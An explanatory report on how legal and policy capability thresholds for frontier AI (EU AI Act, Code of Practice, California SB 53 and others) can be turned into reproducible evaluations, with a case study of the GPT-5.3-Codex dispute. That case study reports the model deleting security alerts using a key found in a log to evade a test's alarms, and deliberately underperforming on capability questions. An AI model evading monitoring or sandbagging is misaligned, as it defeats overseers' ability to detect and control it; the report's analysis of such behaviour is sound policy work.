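# Turning Legal Capability Thresholds for AI into Reproducible Evaluations

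## What is a capability threshold, and what must a test of one show?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a law or a company's policy imposes a duty on the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For example, if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or copy itself onto other machines, its developer may have to guard the model's files more closely, add safeguards or hold back a release. Lawmakers and companies aim these thresholds at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A frontier model acquires its skills by training on very large quantities of data, rather than having them programmed one by one, so its developers often learn what it can do only by testing it.

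A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Some evaluations look like exams. Others give the model a job, such as finding a flaw in a program, or have volunteers attempt a task with and without its help. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model's capability, which is how it could behave, from its alignment, which is how it would behave. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still be able to answer them, and anyone who removes the refusals can then get the answers.

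Any threshold sets a sharp cutoff on something that changes gradually. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, compare it to a speed limit, where choosing 65 miles per hour over 66 is arbitrary but governments still do it. A radar gun measures the speed that the law limits, but no instrument measures "ability to help with a weapon". Somebody has to build one, and anyone hurt by the result has a reason to dispute its design.

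### Compute, capability and risk

A legal duty can depend on the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, or the harm it is likely to cause. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call these compute, capability and risk thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, which would take about a thousand of these chips a year at full speed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and no longer in force, used 10²⁶.

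Lawmakers like training compute as a measure for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. It is easy to calculate, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing trade secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold spares small firms. Compute is also somewhat related to danger, because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and more capable models can do more harm.

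Compute is only loosely connected to capability, though. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years.

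Ability also grows after training, which a count of training operations misses. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points to models that reason at length or try many answers before settling on one, and to scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. According to Ansari, an ability that requires 10²⁶ training operations in a model answering in a single pass may require only 10²⁴ in a model that uses these methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one, among the ways a capable model could stay under a legal threshold.

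A fixed number can also cover too many models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act, is intended for some 5 to 15 companies. In an accompanying statement, the independent experts who led its drafting warn that the 10²⁵ threshold may cover hundreds of models within a few years. American export controls had the same problem in the 1990s, when a definition of "supercomputer" in millions of operations per second kept covering ordinary commercial machines. The measure itself eventually became obsolete.

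The computer scientist Sara Hooker has called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted" for similar reasons. Heim and Koessler reply that compute should serve only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination. This is a good defence of a law that then tests the models above the threshold. But the filter would still miss a dangerous model below the threshold, and Heim and Koessler concede that compute alone cannot determine which safeguards a model needs.

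Aviation rules in the United States regulate risk directly. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues think thresholds of this sort would be ideal for AI in theory, since harm is what the public cares about. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, because they depend on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent those people are and how well society can defend itself. They advise deciding first how much harm is tolerable, then tracing how a given ability could lead to that harm, and setting a capability threshold where the risk becomes too great. Developers then test for the ability.

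Capability is closer to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds, while regulators have relied on compute, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes. Laws can also combine triggers, which widens their reach if either trigger is enough and narrows it if both are required. An early version of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, covered models above 10²⁶ operations *or* with comparable performance. The final version required 10²⁶ operations *and* a training cost above $100 million.

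The two approaches have begun to converge in the EU. The European Commission's chapter asks companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities. Capabilities are difficult to measure in this way. The revoked executive order covered models with "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* concludes that nobody can establish such performance as objectively and certainly as they can count operations.

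### From the words of a law to a finding

Five steps lead from a phrase in a law to a finding about a particular model: the legal wording, a definition of the ability, tasks that represent it, a score obtained under stated conditions, and a decision rule that turns the score into a legal conclusion. The first four have counterparts in the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure abstract and contested ideas. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, apply the social science method to AI. They observe that AI researchers tend to go from a broad idea to a test with little or no definition in between.

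Each step leaves a lot undecided. For example, the frontier AI law *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk to include a model "providing expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon.

The wording of a threshold can be ambiguous. "Expert-level" could mean that the help is as good as an expert's, or it could describe what the person receiving the help is now able to do. It is also unclear whether a model "provides" assistance that it could give but normally refuses. Such disputes arise even where a text looks plain. Article 51 of the EU AI Act seems to bring a model under the stricter rules if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the model must also pose a systemic risk as the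 Act defines it. On that reading, a capability test alone could not show that the stricter rules apply.

Next, someone has to define the ability. Suppose an evaluator decides that expert-level assistance means advice as useful to a biology graduate as advice from a scientist with a doctorate and five years of laboratory experience. A developer could object that the proper comparison is with weapons specialists, who are far rarer and know different things. The executive order used a different standard, "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts", which a model might meet without equalling any expert.

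The legal system determines who has the final say on a definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a dispute over a federal energy law covering "small electric motors". The Department of Energy read the phrase to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small, and in 2011 a federal court deferred to the department. The Supreme Court ended this kind of deference in *Loper Bright* (2024). Unless Congress has assigned an agency to define a term, a federal judge would now choose between the rival definitions.

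Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use substitute tasks, such as written questions about laboratory faults or practical work with harmless microbes. A critic can object that a written exam doesn't test manual skill, or that the questions cover only making an agent, while the Californian definition also covers releasing it.

A score means little without the test conditions. Suppose human experts average 60 per cent on the written questions and the model gets 57. The evaluator may have tested the public version, which refuses some of the questions, or a version not trained to refuse them. The model may or may not have had internet access, and it may have had one attempt or several. Changing any of these conditions might raise its score above 60.

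The last step is to apply a rule that turns 57 into a yes or a no. Suppose the uncertainty is 5 points either way. If the rule only compares the two averages, the model is below the threshold. If the rule treats the threshold as met unless the evaluator can rule that out, the same model is over it, because the true figure could be as high as 62. The Commission's chapter is more cautious than the first rule because it requires a safety margin that allows for, among other things, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, but it doesn't specify the size of the margin.

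### Validity, repeatability and reproducibility

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A quiz on textbook virology has low construct validity as a test of the ability to rescue a failed experiment, because a good memory is enough to pass it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading AI conferences, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading, and that policy based on such scores lacks solid evidence.

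A test result is internally valid if it is true within the test itself and not produced by a flaw in the method. For example, if the questions and answers were on the web when the developer gathered its training data, the model may just be repeating memorized answers.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta testing whether its Llama 3 model would comply with requests for harmful content. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards with a little further training, so the result was weak evidence about real-world risk.

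Repeatability is agreement between repeated runs by the same laboratory under the same conditions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so their scores can differ between runs. Paskov and colleagues cite an experiment with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, in which the scores were noisy across ten runs. A laboratory that ran the test only once would not have known whether its score was unusually high or low.

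An evaluation is reproducible if a different laboratory can run it and get results that agree with the original ones. Suppose a government laboratory puts the same questions to the model that scored 57 and gets 41, because the developer never disclosed its scaffold. Both laboratories believed they were running the same test, but the different scaffolds made them different tests.

Agreement of this kind does not prove validity, because two laboratories can get the same result on a test that measures the wrong thing. The glossary of the Commission's chapter has entries for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but none for construct validity or repeatability. These omissions are partly offset, because the entry on internal validity mentions repeated runs, and Paskov and colleagues count construct validity as part of external validity. Still, a company could describe in detail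 how its test setting differs from the real world without showing that its tasks represent the ability in question.

### Who relies on the result

A developer needs answers quickly, often several times while building one model, and the Commission's chapter allows lighter tests for that purpose. An auditor, who checks the developer's claims from outside, needs records of the method and enough access to rerun parts of it. A regulator has to treat competing companies alike and may have to act against one of them. Paskov and colleagues explain that under the AI Act, the developer, the EU's AI Office or independent experts working for that office may run evaluations, and the results could lead to demands for safeguards, removal from the market or fines. A court usually gets involved only after someone disputes the finding, so it hears the evidence together with the opponent's challenge to it.

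The developer of the model that scored 57 against the experts' 60 decides to treat it as dangerous and adds safeguards. This is a sensible internal decision, because missing a real danger might kill people, while a false alarm costs money. The company wrote its own threshold, so it can decide what the threshold means without having to persuade anyone else.

A regulator might want to fine a second company that got the same 57 and took no precautions. The company's lawyers could contest the reading of "expert-level", the choice of experts, the missing tasks, the test conditions and the decision rule. The regulator would have to defend each of these under rules of evidence that apply to the method as well as the result. Even if it succeeded, a score of 57 suggests that the model is more likely to be below the experts' average than above it. A judge would therefore have a reason to find for the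 second company, based on the same doubt that justified precautions at the first.

An agency could prevent some of these arguments by writing a particular test into its regulations, but in the United States that test would be hard to update. Van Arsdale and Frazier explain in *Defining “Frontier AI”* (2023) that a federal regulation can adopt an outside technical standard only in a specified version, and cannot update automatically when the standard changes. Agencies estimate that issuing a rule takes from six months to more than four years. By the time a judge applied the test, it could be several generations of models out of date but still legally binding.

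## What do current laws require developers to measure?

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, the main frontier AI laws now in force, do not specify a test or a passing score. Both use training compute to determine which companies have the heaviest duties, and in practice both leave those companies to write their own capability thresholds. The EU requires much more of the tests than California does, and it can run its own tests.

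### The AI Act's moving threshold

The AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a page in its online edition of the Act, gives the definition from Article 3(65). A systemic risk is specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies and products that use the model. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

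So a lot depends on what counts as a high-impact capability. Article 3(64) of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the leading models. This compares a model with its rivals rather than with a fixed level of ability. Suppose a model released in 2025 can talk a biology graduate through a difficult laboratory procedure, and only two other models can do the same. It plausibly meets the definition. Although the procedure would be just as dangerous in 2027, a model released then with the same skill might not meet the definition, because the best models would be far more capable.

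A fixed level would also have been a problem, because lawmakers would have had to choose it in 2024 for models that nobody had seen. Under the moving definition, the rules keep applying to the leading companies without an amendment to the law. But the definition doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced, whether a model has to match them overall or only in one field, or how close a score must be to count as a match. As a result, a model that leads in chemistry and trails in everything else might or might not meet it.

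The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, describes two ways a model can enter the category. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities according to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", though the article doesn't name any. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers.

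Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation. According to a summary quoted in *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis of the Californian bill, they include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost and energy of training, the results of capability evaluations, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A very popular model could therefore come under the stricter rules with fairly ordinary test scores.

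Article 51 names no benchmarks, so classification depends mostly on training compute. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the developer should notify the AI Office within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers reserve their chips long in advance, so they may have to notify the office before there is a model to test.

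A developer can contest the presumption, but it has to demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Placing the burden of proof on the developer is sensible because the developer knows the model best. However, it also gives the developer a reason to test the model badly, since a low score exempts the model from the rules.

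Over time, more developers will probably have a good argument, because a growing share of the models above 10²⁵ FLOP will be well behind the leaders. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice urged the Commission to set up a "rapid and reliable mechanism" for these challenges. They also suggested that the Commission announce plans to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

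Article 51 requires the Commission to update the thresholds and add benchmarks when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Under Recital 111, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, both should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren's *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), an outside study, with a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The compute figure in the July 2026 text was still 10²⁵.

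Once a model is in the category, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written to support a particular law, developers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. A developer that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

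### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* is much more specific and lists four risks that every signatory must assess. The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or significantly increasing the harm they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. For cyber offence, the Chapter applies the same test to large-scale, sophisticated attacks. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what people believe or do by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers.

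An evaluator could not score a model directly against these descriptions of harm. "Lowering the barriers" implies a comparison, but the chapter doesn't specify whether to compare the model with a search engine, a textbook or last year's models. It also doesn't give a number for "significantly".

Measure 4.1 of the chapter requires the developer to fill these gaps. For each of the four risks, the developer has to set measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It also has to describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. The developer therefore has to describe the next level of danger before a model reaches it, whereas a company that waited for the results could always set the next tier just above them.

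The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for weak testing, improvements in the model after the test, ways around the safeguards, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. A company that has repeatedly underestimated its models should use a larger margin. But two companies could sign the same Code, set quite different biological thresholds, and both comply, as long as each could justify its choice to the AI Office.

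The chapter is stricter about test quality. Its Appendix 3 requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from "the same input data, computational techniques, code, and model evaluation conditions", so that others can validate or improve on them. A developer can demonstrate this through independent reproduction, through peer review, or by securely giving the AI Office enough of the data, code and documentation. A result can therefore count as reproducible before anyone has reproduced it. The definition also sets no limit on how much two results can differ and still count as consistent.

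Developers must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Testers need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power to rerun tests, and enough staff to find software bugs that lower the score. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also suggests qualifications for testers, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field.

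The developer sends the AI Office a report before the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. The report has to explain how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how it elicited the model's capabilities, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five samples might show that the model refused to answer or that a grading program marked correct answers wrong, but they won't reveal much about a test with thousands of questions. The Office can request more.

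Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One applies to a developer that searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but found no one qualified. That developer can proceed without the external evaluation but must count its absence as additional uncertainty.

The other exception, set out in Appendix 2, is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The older model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter in 2025, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer then runs lightweight benchmarks on both models. The new model must score no higher than the older one on every benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error", and must not differ in any known way that would materially increase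 the risk.

It is hard to say how strict this is, because it depends almost entirely on how much error counts as negligible. Suppose a developer compares the two models on ten independent benchmarks. If they are equally able and chance makes the new model as likely to score above the old one as below it, the new model has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring below on all ten. The chapter also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, which makes the comparison stricter. But developers may disregard minor increases in capability, so small increases could add up as each fully assessed model becomes the reference for the next.

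### The EU's power to run its own tests

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself when the information it has requested from the developer isn't enough to assess compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Independent experts may carry out the evaluation, and a developer that refuses access can be fined.

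The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, because an evaluator with slow access might not manage enough attempts to see what the model can do. It can also require the developer to switch off logging, which would keep the company from recording the test questions.

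Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership or staff with the developer, and any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the choice. If the danger is urgent, the Commission can order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This requires only a prima facie finding (one that looks sound at first sight) that the developer has broken the Act.

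A developer facing a fine gets more protection. It receives preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer in writing with evidence. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can generally see unredacted documents in the Commission's file, although its own employees cannot. The outside experts can then look for faults in an evaluation and perhaps repeat it. The minimum of 21 days may be too short for this, because the appropriate time for running a test under the Code is 20 business days, or four weeks.

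According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation covers access, experts and procedure. It doesn't specify how the AI Office should score a model, or how certain the Office must be before concluding that a developer has misjudged a threshold.

### How California makes companies keep their own promises

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" in terms of harm. The enacted definition, reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

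The model also has to be doing one of three things: providing expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

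In July 2025, the draft bill came closer to setting a capability threshold. It defined a "dangerous capability" separately, as a model's capacity to do any of four things, including to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". An evaluator could have tested for this without estimating how many people would die. By September, the drafters had moved the list into the definition of catastrophic risk, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in a second analysis. They had also dropped assistance with cyberattacks. A model that makes a human hacker ten times as productive now seems to fall outside that part of the definition, because the hacker is supervising it.

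The final law omits three duties, all dropped during the same months, that would have made the tests easier to check. The July amendments would have required developers to publish how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. Developers would also have had to tell the Attorney General when a model first reached one of their own thresholds. From 2030, they would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, who would have reported any part of a company's safety protocol that was too unclear to determine whether the company had complied.

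The final law also excludes the risk from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". The source has to be something other than a foundation model, so a developer can't rely on this exclusion because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. A high score on a quiz of facts from published textbooks therefore could not establish a catastrophic risk. The evaluator would have to show what the model adds to public sources.

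That is easy to show for a recipe that exists nowhere else, but harder for a model that gathers scattered facts, corrects the mistakes in them and explains why an experiment failed. In its July analysis, the committee treated this kind of help as the main difference between a frontier model and a search engine, which might point someone to information on deadly pathogens but wouldn't guide them through making one. The analysis supports reading the exclusion narrowly, but the committee wrote it before the bill contained the exclusion.

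California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, but it doesn't require any particular test. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, and uses outside evaluators. The company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model.

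Because the law requires developers to "comply with" their own frameworks, the state can enforce those frameworks. Suppose a company promises in its framework to add safeguards before releasing a dangerous model, and defines a model as dangerous if novices using it complete at least twice as many steps of a laboratory task as novices with only the internet. In a trial, novices using the company's new model complete 2.3 times as many steps, and the company releases it without the safeguards. The Attorney General could make a case from the framework, the trial result and the release, without having to prove that the model could help kill 50 people or that twice as many steps is the right threshold.

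The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow the framework, and only the Attorney General can sue. For a company that only just meets the revenue requirement, one violation would cost at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception applies only to the ban on such statements, so a company that honestly misread its own threshold might still have broken its framework.

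A company can avoid trouble under this law by promising little. The law makes precise promises riskier than vague ones, although evaluators need precise ones. If the framework in the example had said "meaningful assistance" instead of "twice as many steps", the Attorney General would first have to establish what the company meant. A company can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

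Thresholds from 2025 show the problem. The committee's July analysis quotes a Google threshold that covers models that could "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks" and cut their cost or resources by a factor of ten or more. This threshold contains a number, but an evaluator would still have to decide which attacks to estimate costs for and what kind of attacker to assume. The same analysis quotes OpenAI's biology threshold, which asks whether a model could "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats" and contains no number. The committee hoped that outside experts would test models against the companies' own thresholds and verify their reports. With wording like this, two experts could run the same experiment, get the same result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

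### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news service The Paypers, reports that it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California normally allows 15 days. According to the Californian committee, the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher, with independent audits and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. That maximum is now $1 million.

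Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors will have to look for problems every year, whereas California's Attorney General may depend on a whistleblower or an incident to learn of them. But an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own framework won't find out whether the framework's thresholds make sense. The audit's quality also depends on how independent the auditor is from the company that pays for it.

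The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

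Three proposals in Congress, none of them law in early December 2026, would give the government a much larger role in testing. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. A regulator with the power to block a model would have to decide for itself what level of capability is too high and defend that decision against the company.

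| Instrument | Trigger | Who defines the capability threshold | Tests required | Who checks | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | The Act, by comparison with the most advanced models | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | AI Office and the experts it appoints | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
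| EU Code of Practice | Signature by the developer of a model with systemic risk | The developer, in measurable tiers | Rigorous, reproducible evaluations covering four named risks | AI Office, and external evaluators with two exceptions | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | The developer, in its framework | Whatever the framework promises | Attorney General | In force since January 2026 |
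| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | The developer, in its framework | No single test for all developers | State authorities | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The developer, in its framework | No single test for all developers | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
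| White House accord | Signature by the company | Nobody yet | None yet; standards for internal controls due 31 January 2027 | Auditors hired by the companies | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Frontier models, with details differing by proposal | Largely a new federal regulator | Government evaluations | The same regulator | Not law |

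## How have disputes over thresholds played out so far?

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. The dispute was mostly about how to read OpenAI's own safety policy. In September, the same group accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk ratings it had promised. California's Attorney General took OpenAI to court in November, but the case was about what its models had done during testing and was brought under laws much older than SB 53.

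### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in real attacks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, along with a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High but would treat it as High because it could not rule this out.

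To reach that decision, OpenAI had looked at past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced ways to exploit software, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do more damage or avoid detection. The company chose a benchmark for each skill and set a threshold score. Passing all three was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

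On the first benchmark, a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, the new model did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The second, CVE-Bench, tests whether a model can find and exploit real flaws in web applications. The new model succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts and the old one in 87 per cent. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102. Yet CVE-Bench was OpenAI's benchmark for consistency, and OpenAI had judged the older model not consistent enough to be High. If that judgement depended mainly on this score, a few lucky attempts could have changed the classification.

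The improvement was much clearer on the Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated networks in which the model must plan and carry out a whole attack. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. A pass required only one success in 16 attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the networks lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. Its definition of High refers to hardened targets, so the benchmark doesn't test part of the ability in that definition.

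In one scenario the score depended on what the evaluators counted as cheating. The model had to get past a network's alarms. It set off too many of them, found a key in a log file, used the key to delete the alerts and then completed the task. OpenAI treated the exposed key as a mistake in the test and fixed it. The model then failed, and the company recorded a fail, although it described the trick as "realistic but unintended tradecraft". Counting the scenario as a pass would have raised the total to 13.

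Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86 per cent of its network attack challenges, 72 per cent of those on finding and exploiting flaws, and 53 per cent of those on evading detection. GPT-5.2-thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100, 80 and 53 per cent. Irregular used a different scaffold for each model, so the scores aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints.

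The evidence for a High rating was therefore suggestive at best, and treating the model as High was a sensible precaution. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, based its complaint on that classification, arguing that OpenAI had failed to do what its framework required for a High model.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with High cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. OpenAI had added safeguards against human hackers, such as monitoring conversations and checking the identity of some users. The Midas Project said the company didn't appear to have added the required safeguards against the model itself.

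OpenAI replied that those safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

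OpenAI's reading makes some sense. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer, and a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to do so. But the Midas Project's reading is closer to the policy as Nolan describes it, in which High cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards. If the framework had plainly stated a second condition, OpenAI would have had no reason to call the wording ambiguous.

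The timing of OpenAI's clarification is also a problem. SB 53 allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification, and a clarification in a system card on release day doesn't clearly count as either. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. A judge might read the ambiguity against OpenAI because it wrote the text, as in contract law. But a framework isn't a contract, and a judge might hesitate to fine a company for breaking an unclear rule.

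Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed to find that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no definitive test for this, so it relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and concluded that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability. OpenAI thus counted the model as below the autonomy threshold because it hadn't seen the model cross it, whereas for cybersecurity it had counted the model as High because it couldn't rule that out. The Midas Project objected that the company could not prove the absence of autonomy, since its previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

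The system card had evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that this was the first model it had seen reliably control a machine over an unstable connection. However, Irregular found that when the model stopped working on a challenge, it had often asked for hints or given up, contrary to its instructions, and the testers had to tell it to continue.

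The missing safeguards might have mattered in practice, because hiding capabilities is one of the behaviours they are meant to prevent. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model for deception, found low rates overall. But it also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities in subjects such as biology and chemistry.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No official ruling on the two readings appears to have followed.

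### Astra and the missing risk tiers

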